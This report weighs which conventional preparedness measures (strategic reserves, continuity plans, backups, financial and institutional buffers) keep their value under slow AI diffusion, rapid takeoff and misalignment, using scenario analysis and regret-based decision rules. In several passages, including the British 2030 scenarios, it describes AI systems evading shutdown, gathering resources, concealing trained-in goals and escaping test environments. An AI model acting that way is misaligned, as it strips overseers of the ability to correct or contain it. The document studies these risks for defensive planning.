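# Which conventional preparedness measures keep their value across transformative AI scenarios

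## What is conventional preparedness, and which AI futures must it face?

Conventional preparedness is what governments, firms and households do in advance to reduce the harm from a disaster. They fill warehouses, write continuity plans, install spare generators, save money and fund trained organisations. Most of these measures rest on a buffer, meaning spare money, stock, capacity or authority held ready to absorb a shock. Their designers had wars, bad harvests, recessions, storms and epidemics in mind. Officials and researchers now also plan for transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence whose effects on the economy and society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. They disagree about how fast it will come and whether people will stay in charge of it, and the value of conventional measures depends on both.

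Three scenarios cover most of that disagreement. In slow diffusion, AI changes society over decades, because adoption and institutions limit how fast it can. In rapid takeoff, AI speeds up its own development and brings decades of change in years or less, while still doing what its operators want. In the misalignment scenario, capable AI systems pursue goals their operators did not intend, suddenly or gradually.

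Suppose a city keeps three months of grain in a public store. Under slow diffusion, the store serves its usual purpose of feeding the city through a drought or a port blockage until trade recovers. Under rapid takeoff, the grain may sit unused for years, since better software alone doesn't make harvests fail, but it is still useful if fuel supplies, shipping or prices become unstable while the economy reorganises. In the misalignment scenario, the store might be the city's most valuable possession for the three months it lasts, provided that people can open it, mill the grain and move it without the software that normally schedules the work.

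An unemployment fund shows almost the opposite pattern. It suits recessions, when some workers lose their jobs, everyone else's contributions support them for a few months, and most find work again. Slow diffusion would look fairly similar. In a rapid takeoff, the fund would run out much faster. If it can pay one worker in twenty for a year, it can pay three in twenty for only four months, and contributions would shrink as claims grew. Society may be much richer by then, so a government that can tax the profits could refill the fund. In a sudden misalignment scenario, with payment systems down and shops empty, the money would be useless. In a gradual one, payments might still arrive on time while recipients lose their say over everything else.

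### Five families of measures

Strategic reserves are physical stocks of goods a country cannot go long without, such as fuel, food, medicine and spare equipment. Western governments built up their oil reserves after Arab exporters cut supplies in 1973, and reserves are still meant to cover a shortage until supply resumes.

Continuity of government means plans to keep lawful authority and essential state functions going when a state loses leaders, sites or systems. Cold War planners prepared for a nuclear strike on the capital by building bunkers and drawing up lists of successors.

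Redundant infrastructure means backups, such as a hospital generator, a second power line or a spare data centre. Engineers design it to handle worn-out parts and bad weather, and they usually assume that two copies will not fail at the same time for the same reason.

Financial buffers include household savings, bank capital, insurance pools and public rainy-day funds. They are meant for recessions, illness, fires and bank runs. They all depend on money still buying things, and insurance also depends on losses falling on a few policyholders at a time.

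Institutional buffers are standing agencies, trained staff and legal powers kept ready for use, such as a public health institute or an emergency statute. They have to exist in advance because epidemics and earthquakes are too rare for an ordinary ministry to stay in practice, and assembling staff after one strikes takes too long.

Most of these measures are designed for a shock that lasts a limited time, leaves enough of the world intact to send help, and does not adapt to the defences. War is the exception to the last assumption, so continuity planning and some strategic reserves have always allowed for an enemy who picks targets.

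### Capability, adoption and alignment

Arguments about AI timing often run together things that can happen years apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, separate three stages. First a system with some capability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Then firms and agencies build it into products and workflows. Only later do productivity, labour markets or national security measurably shift. (Language models drafted most of the study's prose and RAND staff checked it, which matters less for a set of distinctions than it would for a measurement.)

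The gaps between stages can be short or long. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capabilities improve, while diffusion is how quickly existing capabilities change the economy. Researchers measure takeoff in different ways. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls a takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes to days and "moderate" if it lasts months to years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic output, and calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles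 in one. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than historical growth.

Fast takeoff with slow diffusion is an especially awkward combination for planners. Capabilities advance quickly inside a few laboratories while shops, offices and official statistics look much as before, and outsiders learn of the advance only when a company decides to deploy. A government that waits for unemployment figures to rise would start preparing very late.

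Alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their operators intend, is separate from either speed. Aligned systems could improve very quickly, and an economy could adopt misaligned ones gradually over twenty years, with each purchase seeming sensible.

### What the scenarios mean for a planner

For someone deciding what to stockpile or whom to train, the scenarios differ on five points.

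| | Slow diffusion | Rapid takeoff | Misalignment scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decades | Years or less | Sudden or gradual |
| Warning time | Years, with signs in public data | Months, perhaps visible only to developers | Possibly none, if systems conceal their goals |
| What breaks | Occupations, some firms, parts of the tax base | Labour markets, prices, official planning cycles | Whatever the systems can reach or already run |
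| Intelligent opponent | People using AI | People using far stronger AI | The AI systems themselves, perhaps people as well |
| Lawful authority | Survives | Survives in law but may lag behind events | May collapse, or survive in name only |

Warning time matters because every measure has a lead time, the time between deciding on it and being able to use it. A government can write a new benefit rule in weeks if it must, but it cannot build a grain terminal or train a corps of engineers that quickly. Under rapid takeoff, a measure with a five-year lead time will be available only if it is already in place when the warning comes.

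The opponent matters even more, because a storm damages a backup generator only by accident, while an opponent who knows about it attacks it first or waits until the fuel runs out. The slow diffusion and rapid takeoff scenarios also have opponents, since criminals and hostile states use whatever AI they can get, but those people want money or territory and can be deterred or bargained with. Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI system could be. The possibility of facing one is not remote enough to ignore, given that AI systems have already got out of test environments.

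Lawful authority is the easiest of the five to overlook, because planners assume it in nearly every public measure. Releasing a reserve, for example, requires someone to give the order and someone else to believe it is genuine.

### Loss of control and gradual disempowerment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition and builds its framework for responding to incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The same difference matters for preparedness, because food stocks, spare equipment and a working government can help people recover if recovery is possible, but can do little more than make life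 more bearable for a while if it is not.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared a range of definitions of loss of control and found no common one; some refer to control, others to human oversight. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that the term covers a very wide spectrum, and on the loosest reading it would include even a chatbot that gets round one of its restrictions. The definition above excludes that case because regaining control takes almost no effort.

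*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if disruption is severe enough. Cascading failures in power grids and payment networks might leave nobody in charge. If so, a buffer that limits disruption also protects control, and the case for ordinary preparedness is stronger than takeover stories suggest.

People can also lose control without any disruption. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people losing influence step by step as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on them. It argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. This second safeguard is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. In the United States, about 60% of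 GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP.

If human work is no longer needed, both figures come under pressure. Wages stop being the main way money reaches households, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Voters might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that gain from replacing people can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and opinion, so a loss of influence in one sphere contributes to a loss in another. This could all happen without AI systems plotting against people, and Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop it.

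In the milder version, people stay comfortable and lose only their relative influence. In the harsher one, they cannot outbid AI systems for land, energy and raw materials, and struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich by the usual measures. Emergency planning suits neither version well, because there is no single moment when an official would decide to release stockpiled supplies.

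*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this family of scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, because a technology that stalls for ten years would give unions, courts and voters time to react. Still, gradual disempowerment can occur even if AI spreads slowly and systems comply perfectly. In the misalignment scenario, it is the slow route to loss of control.

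### The British scenarios for 2030

Governments have begun to test their plans against AI futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that British departments were already using for this purpose. The original method combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, giving 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted to narrow a shortlist of 13 to five. The new edition adds labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty and scores every scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

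| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high security score means that AI systems act as intended and malicious use stays limited. Even at a capability score of 1, AI systems are substantially stronger than those of 2026.

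In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, a market correction temporarily weakens economic growth, and job losses are mostly limited to junior and routine roles. In Open Frontier, AI capability is equally modest, but models that anyone can download and modify come close to the best commercial ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, habit and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate from 2029, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit goes abroad. Income tax receipts fall as welfare spending rises, so the country as a whole faces the same problem as the unemployment fund.

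Those two scenarios have the same capability score but very different labour markets, so adoption deserves its own axis. Similarly, alignment can fail without a takeoff. In Open Frontier, AI is relatively weak, yet operators sometimes lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown.

Take-Off, however, combines rapid progress with misalignment. From 2029 its leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and compress decades of scientific work into years. The leading system has also acquired goals during training that it conceals, and it has significant control over critical systems. The Government Office for Science plausibly links the two through an arms race between the United States and China that pushes safety aside. But if a planner tests an unemployment fund against Take-Off and it fails, the planner cannot tell whether speed or misalignment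 caused the failure, and the remedies differ. More flexible taxation might fix a failure caused by speed but not one caused by misalignment. Rapid takeoff as defined here would score 5 on capability and 4 or 5 on security, and no scenario in the British set has that combination.

The other four are also imperfect matches. Slow Burn is closest to slow diffusion. Transformation Economy falls between scenarios, because jobs disappear at roughly takeoff speed while capability has only stayed on trend. The Government Office for Science also left out any policy response by the British government and gave no probabilities. It expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another, as it would if a slow decade ended in a sudden breakthrough.

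### Who expects which future

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the most developed recent case for expecting institutions to set the pace of change. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree both with people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and with people who want technology to fit existing professions and rules without changing them. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients gain little until testing becomes faster. They want researchers to study such bottlenecks and then try to ease them.

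The position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", a word some readers misread as "unimportant". The view is fairly encouraging for preparedness because it implies that institutions will survive and have time to learn, so existing measures need reform more than replacement. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risk and want to make it central.

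The opposing view rests on a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of AI research, which produces better AI, which takes over more. Sarma and colleagues describe a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which even partial automation has this effect, so AI might take a few years, instead of decades, to go from helping human researchers a little to being able to replace them. Forecasters who hold this view tend to expect human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The main objection is that automating research may not speed up progress. Ideas may get harder to find, experiments still need chips and data, and more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present rate.

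Evidence from late 2026 partly supports both camps. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It followed up in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

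Success rates that double or nearly triple in seven months are what the feedback loop would look like early on. Yet the agents' success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs and only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users, and a research programme tends to move at the speed of its slowest stage. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research from start to finish, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers outright. Both camps still have evidence for their view, so a planner has to take both futures seriously and needs a decision rule that works without agreement on how likely each one is.

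### Adapting society as well as restricting AI

Most proposals for managing AI risk try to change which systems exist or who can use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls these capability-modifying interventions and argues that they become less effective over time, because training a model of given strength keeps getting cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020; two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. As more developers can afford to train such models, a government would have to supervise ever smaller ones. The paper therefore adds societal adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from AI without changing what it can do or how widely it has spread. Climate policy has long made the same distinction between cutting emissions and building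 sea walls.

The framework has five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Adaptation applies to the last three. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or costlier, defence stops that use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider impact. For an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, avoidance might be better detection of intruders, and defence might be software that finds and patches weaknesses first. The remedies listed are compensation schemes, backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

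Nearly all conventional preparedness belongs under remedy, and much of its appeal is that it works even if no one knows which company built the system or why it misbehaved. Stored grain, for example, can feed people after a drought or a cyberattack. But a remedy needs something left to repair, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms may become permanent if left unchecked even briefly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that layered safeguards mainly address accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and may do less against systemic risks, which seem to include gradual disempowerment.

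Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. A government could repeat this cycle many times under slow diffusion, restocking its warehouses based on what it learned. In a rapid takeoff, the risks it identified may change before it finishes one cycle, and it would have to rely on the supplies it already had.

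## How can a measure be judged when the future is unknown?

Most governments decide what to prepare for by ranking risks. Officials describe a bad but believable version of each hazard, estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and concentrate on the hazards that score high on both. In the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), for example, analysts write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each threat to health, then score it from 1 to 5 for likelihood over the next five years and again for impact. Britain's National Risk Register applies a similar method to emergencies of every kind. In its July 2026 edition, the most severe risks were loss of drinking water and a pandemic, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from BCI, a professional body for continuity managers.

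Ranking hazards works well for river floods, because engineers have long records of how often rivers rise and what damage they do. Nobody has such records for transformative AI. The assessment behind the British register also excludes much of the problem, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. The assessment omits emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials think less likely than once in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as a long-term pressure, so a sudden AI emergency is not listed. Even a top-ranked hazard may arrive in a different form, as happened when Britain had planned for influenza and faced a coronavirus.

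In what planners call "predict-then-act", people forecast the future and then choose a plan to fit the forecast. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes how this can lead to gridlock, where people argue about the forecast and never make a plan, or to overconfidence, where they settle on one forecast and the plan fails if that forecast is wrong. Gridlock is more likely for AI because experts are so divided on its timing.

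### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making starts with a plan and searches for futures in which it fails. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed the method at RAND for what they call deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely different developments are, or how to value the results. Transformative AI meets all three conditions, since researchers disagree about whether automated research would speed up its own progress, when that might happen, and whether a rich society whose citizens have lost their influence would be a success.

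*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the method's four steps with a water supplier in Southern California, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency. In 2005 the agency wrote a 25-year plan that relied on more groundwater and far more recycled water but ignored climate change.

First, the people involved in the decision list their goals, their options and the things they cannot predict or control. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate.

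Second, analysts run a computer model many times, each time with different assumptions. Here they used 200 sets of assumptions, which varied the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out its plan. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

Third, they look for what the failures have in common. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and only in combination: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it seeping into the aquifers, and climate change affecting imports more than expected. If any one of these was absent, the plan did reasonably well.

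Fourth, they compare alternatives and what each would cost or require. One alternative kept the plan but added a check every five years on the gap between supply and demand, with extra measures ready if the gap grew too large. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose this option and also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water straight away, which left 25 failures. Analysts can repeat the cycle with each improved plan until the decision-makers are satisfied.

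The agency won support even from customers who doubted climate change, because they could see where the plan was weak without accepting a forecast. A government divided over AI timelines might hope to win support in the same way.

The method can also expose an unnoticed assumption. When the US Congress was debating whether to renew federal support for terrorism insurance in 2007, its budget office and the Treasury both estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that two mattered most, the chance of an attack causing losses above $40 billion and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would choose to pay for. The official estimates had assumed Congress would pay for none of them, and almost any other assumption reversed the answer. An AI contingency plan could easily contain a similar unnoticed assumption,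 such as that the telephones will work.

Analysts can leave out futures that the available information refutes. Lempert and colleagues count any other future as plausible, and they would rather include an impossible one than leave out one that matters. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the OECD judged four broad classes of AI progress plausible up to 2030. In the slowest, progress stalls and capabilities stay largely unchanged. Fast progress during 2026 does not rule out a later plateau, so by this test a planner should still include the stall.

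The method has two limits when applied to AI. First, the water agency had a model that turned rainfall into costs, but nobody has a comparable model of a society with superintelligent machines, so planners have to rely on a few coarse scenarios and their own judgement. Second, strategies may not be able to adapt quickly enough. Lempert and colleagues found that good long-term strategies usually adapt. In their test case, on economic growth and the environment, no fixed strategy performed well in every scenario. The most robust strategy set ten-year targets and adjusted policy every year to meet them, easing off if the cost grew too high. But a check every five years, which greatly improved the water plan, would be nearly useless in a rapid takeoff. They also warn that decision-makers sometimes feign adaptivity to put off a hard choice.

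### Regret, worked through

To compare plans across futures, the method uses regret, which is the gap between what a choice yields in a scenario and what the best choice for that scenario would have yielded:

regret of a measure in a scenario = best result any available measure achieves there − result of this measure there

Suppose a government can afford only one of three equally priced measures. A general reserve is money and supplies not committed to a particular purpose. An unemployment fund supports people who lose their jobs. A containment capability is the staff, tools and authority to find a runaway AI system, isolate it and switch it off. The payoffs below are invented and represent the harm each measure prevents compared with doing nothing. Regret is in brackets. The last two columns show the average payoff under two opinions about the probabilities of slow diffusion, rapid takeoff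 and misalignment, listed in that order.

| Measure | Slow diffusion | Rapid takeoff | Misalignment | Largest regret | Weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reserve | 3 (3) | 3 (1) | 3 (5) | 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Unemployment fund | 6 (0) | 4 (0) | 0 (8) | 8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Containment capability | 0 (6) | 2 (2) | 8 (0) | 6 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Half fund, half containment | 3 (3) | 3 (1) | 4 (4) | 4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

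Planners can reach different choices from the first three rows without making an arithmetic error. Under the minimax regret rule, which goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage, a planner chooses the measure whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the reserve, whose largest regret is 5. A planner who thinks slow diffusion is the most likely future and uses the first set of weights would choose the fund. One who gives misalignment a weight of 0.4 would choose containment.

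The reserve is a strange winner, though, because it does not come first under any set of probabilities. The payoffs of the fund and the containment capability average 3, 3 and 4 in the three scenarios, so whatever the probabilities, at least one of the two has an expected payoff above 3. On these numbers, a planner with definite probabilities for the scenarios should therefore never buy the reserve. It suits a planner who has none, or a committee that cannot agree on them.

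Removing an option can also change how minimax regret ranks the others. If the fund were not available, the best results would be 3, 3 and 8. The reserve's largest regret would still be 5, but containment's would fall from 6 to 3, so containment would win even though neither measure had changed. Lempert and colleagues add that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters and that it ignores how many people hold a view, so a small group can sway the result by exaggerating its fears. They therefore use regret mainly to search for strategies whose regret stays small across many futures and several sets of values.

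Probabilities can still be useful if the planner asks how much they would have to change to alter the decision. If slow diffusion and rapid takeoff are equally likely, containment becomes a better choice than the fund once the probability of misalignment exceeds one in three. Two officials who put that probability at 5% and 20% would both choose the fund, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement before deciding.

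Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise two philosophical doubts about robustness as a goal. First, measuring how many futures a plan does well in seems similar to assigning those futures probabilities, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. They think this objection may have an answer. Second, they ask why anyone should settle for a plan that is good enough in many futures instead of looking for the most robust one. Their tentative defence draws on approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. If each scenario is a voter and a payoff of at least 3 is acceptable, the reserve gets three votes, the fund two and containment one. This is close to the everyday meaning of a robust measure, one that performs acceptably in every scenario but may be best in none. The result depends heavily on the threshold the planner chooses, since the reserve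 gets no votes if the threshold is 4.

The fourth row of the table splits the money equally between the fund and containment, and assumes that half a capability is worth half as much. On that assumption, the mixture yields 3, 3 and 4, which matches the reserve in two scenarios and beats it in the third. The assumption is reasonable for the fund, since half the money supports half as many people, but it may be quite wrong for containment. A team that can find a runaway system but has no authority to switch it off may achieve nothing, and the mixture would then yield 3, 2 and 0, which is worse than the reserve. The mixture matches or beats the reserve in every scenario only if half the containment budget buys at least half the benefit.

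### Why severity is not enough

A measure should be judged by how much it reduces harm for the money spent, where the reduction is the harm without the measure minus the harm with it. The unemployment fund has a payoff of zero in the worst scenario in the table because it would not change what happens there. Misalignment could be worse than any recession, but that alone does not mean preparing for it must come first.

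Suppose two disasters are equally likely, one causing 1,000 units of harm and the other 50. For the same price, one measure would reduce the harm from the first disaster by a thousandth, and another would reduce the harm from the second by a fifth. The first measure would prevent 1 unit of harm and the second would prevent 10, even though the first disaster is more severe. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations would put the first disaster's harm far above 1,000, which might reverse the result, but they would still have to multiply that harm by the fraction the measure prevents.

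Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated budget allocation under conditions that favour simple risk scores, with independent risks and projects that did not affect each other. Budgets allocated by the size of the risk sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction the same money could have bought. Budgets allocated by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100%, except when they were too small to deal with more than a few risks.

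The popular grid of likelihood against impact can also do worse than choosing at random when the more severe risks are the rarer ones. Cox had warned of this, but the warning had had little effect on public health practice when *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* reviewed it. Many people believe AI risks follow this pattern, with job losses common and fairly mild, and takeover unlikely and extreme.

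### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to judge government preparations across many AI futures. Their August 2026 paper came out of a training programme called the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce. They examine what a government would need to be able to do in each crisis, regardless of how likely the crisis is.

They collected 28 scenarios in four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. To avoid just choosing the scenarios they found most vivid, they sorted each class by three yes-or-no questions and looked for scenarios to fit every combination of answers. For loss of control, the questions were whether few or many actors had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had improved itself. Where several scenarios fitted, they took the more severe.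 They took this care because 12 of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national preparedness planning involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities leaned the same way.

A capability, in their terms, is an action combined with a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. They listed 65 and rated 13. Each rating began with three yes-or-no gates:

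- Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- Would the response fail without it, because nothing could take its place?

The raters then scored each capability on two three-point scales, one for how much it would change the outcome and one for how much damage using it would do. These need separate scores because an action such as shutting down a country's data centres could be both highly effective and highly damaging. To decide when a capability would come into use, the raters went through each scenario in stages and stopped at the first stage where a well-meaning government would need the capability, know that it needed it and be able to use it.

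Mengesha and colleagues then applied five decision rules to the ratings. The first counted the scenarios in which a capability helped without severe side effects. The second counted only those in which it changed the course of the crisis. The third allowed no side effects beyond the cost of the operation itself. The fourth identified capabilities that had no substitute, and the fifth did the same for only the most severe scenarios. They call the first rule "no-regret" and the fourth "minimax", but neither involves calculating regret as in the table above.

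Coordination, meaning mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule, so a government could start on it before choosing a rule. The exception was the second rule, under which mobilising institutions changed the course of the crisis in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use did so in 32%. Coordination therefore resembles the general reserve, which is useful almost everywhere but seldom decisive, and containment resembles the measure of the same name in the table.

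The paper suggests two inexpensive first steps, which are to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and to check which working relationships with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators already exist. Governments often don't take even these steps, and Mengesha's earlier paper explains why. Everyone benefits from coordination, but only some parties have to slow down or pay for standby staff, so each party would rather leave it to the others.

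Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at the same time, with no substitute for any of the 12, while biological scenarios needed far fewer. A government with only eight of the 12 might have no effective response to such a loss of control. If that is right, the half-and-half mixture in the table fails, and spending on containment is worthwhile only if it covers nearly all of the capabilities.

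Governments could not rely on improvisation either, because only one of the 13 capabilities was mostly available without specific preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, against 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do part of the work. Scenarios within a class differed about as much as scenarios in different classes, so a general plan for "AI cyberattacks" may fit some of them badly. The worst scenarios added only one family of needs, the containment of computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. No capability was indispensable in the scenario where a country wins the race to human-level AI. The list may have missed one, or an emergency response may be the wrong tool for that problem.

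All these numbers are provisional. The research team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings for each capability, and describes its sample as underpowered. A full exercise would take thousands of expert judgements. Leaving the scenarios unweighted still involves some prediction, because the choice of scenarios then acts as a set of weights. Every scenario in the collection fits at least two of the British government's five worlds for 2030, but most are closer to Take-Off than to Slow Burn, and only about one in seven fits Slow Burn. The team also preferred crises with a clear trigger or tangible harm, so gradual disempowerment is largely missing. The method shows what governments would need, but not what they already have or when they should acquire the rest. A British review of national capabilities could supply some of the missing inventory if it used AI scenarios.

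The pilot offers little direct evidence about warehouses and savings, since the capabilities it rated are mostly actions a state takes on AI systems or with other institutions. Its questions are more applicable to these measures than its scores are.

### What to leave to later AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets out the deferral argument, which says to leave preparation to AI because it may soon be far more capable, in order to find its limits. On this argument, only alignment needs attention now, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make other preparations irrelevant, while an aligned one will solve the remaining problems better than people can today.

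MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today helps until the better method arrives but will hardly matter afterwards. The same is probably true of much of the analysis behind preparedness, such as working out the best place for a warehouse.

Some challenges arise before AI is capable enough to help with them. AI might distort public debate before it can help protect it, and a small group could use moderately capable systems to seize a country. If the group succeeded, it would control the later superintelligence that might otherwise have restored the balance of power.

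Some opportunities close early. States are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and such rules can last, as the main treaty on outer space has, almost unchanged, for nearly 60 years. Other deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win control of the world's future resources. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of those resources to a one-in-five chance of having them all. They could agree in advance to share, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to sign.

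Other work takes a long time, and more capable AI may not shorten it much. Treaties need negotiation, officials need training, and elected leaders serve fixed terms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a key American meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice. Faster laboratory work would not have shortened that delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer simulation much more than work that depends on slow experiments, and construction is presumably more like the latter. Planners can therefore leave calculations until later, but should start early on constructing buildings, training people and passing laws. Sarma and colleagues add that if the shortest credible timelines are right, many preparations may not be ready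 in time even if work starts now.

Deferral is much harder to justify if AI may be misaligned, because the argument for it depends on later AI being both capable and trustworthy. Suppose a government puts off writing a plan for restarting the power grid manually, expecting AI to write a better one in three years. If the AI conceals goals of its own, the government will be asking for help from the system the plan is meant to guard against. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves include the risk of takeover among the problems to work on early.

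Conventional preparedness still matters under misaligned AI if people could regain control and need to hold out until they do. The sceptic's claim that nothing else matters if AI is misaligned does hold for a takeover that is sudden, complete and permanent. If AI spreads slowly, putting off preparedness in the expectation that AI will help leaves people exposed to storms and recessions, because the help arrives years later than expected.

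Deferring work is therefore a good policy in rapid takeoff but a poor one in the other two scenarios. It makes sense for work that AI could do before the hazard arrives, provided that people could check the result and would not suffer badly if AI never did the work.

### Five questions for any measure

Invented payoffs can show how a rule works, but their false precision makes them a poor basis for judging a real fuel reserve. Answering a few questions separately for each scenario is more honest. The answers lead to one of four verdicts: the measure keeps its value, keeps it if redesigned, becomes irrelevant, or becomes harmful.

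1. **Does the hazard still occur?** AI may remove a hazard, leave it alone or make it worse. If it removes the hazard, the measure is irrelevant there, however well it works. Most hazards will outlast slow diffusion, so this question matters more in the other two scenarios.

2. **Does the measure act in time?** It has to exist before the shock, which depends on its lead time, and it has to take effect before the damage is done. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten times its real speed, lasting 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier. A measure that relies on ministers having a week to think may need rules that they have agreed beforehand.

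3. **Does it depend on something AI may disable or make obsolete?** A warehouse may depend on scheduling software, and an insurance scheme on most people having wages. Dependencies of the first kind can often be fixed by redesign, for instance with paper records and manual controls. The second kind is harder, because the measure may work exactly as planned in an economy that no longer needs it.

4. **Can an opponent use it?** A list of emergency stores helps relief workers and also tells an attacker what to destroy. Authority to cut off networks could pass to whoever can forge an order. This is the commonest route to a verdict of harmful, and a measure can be sound in slow diffusion and dangerous in a misalignment scenario for this reason alone.

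5. **What does it cost if never needed?** The price includes upkeep, stock that spoils, and whatever else the money could have bought. It can also include lost freedom, if the measure is a legal power. A cheap measure that is useful in only one scenario may still be worth having, because the regret of owning it in the other two is small.

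## Do reserves of fuel, medicine and equipment still buy time?

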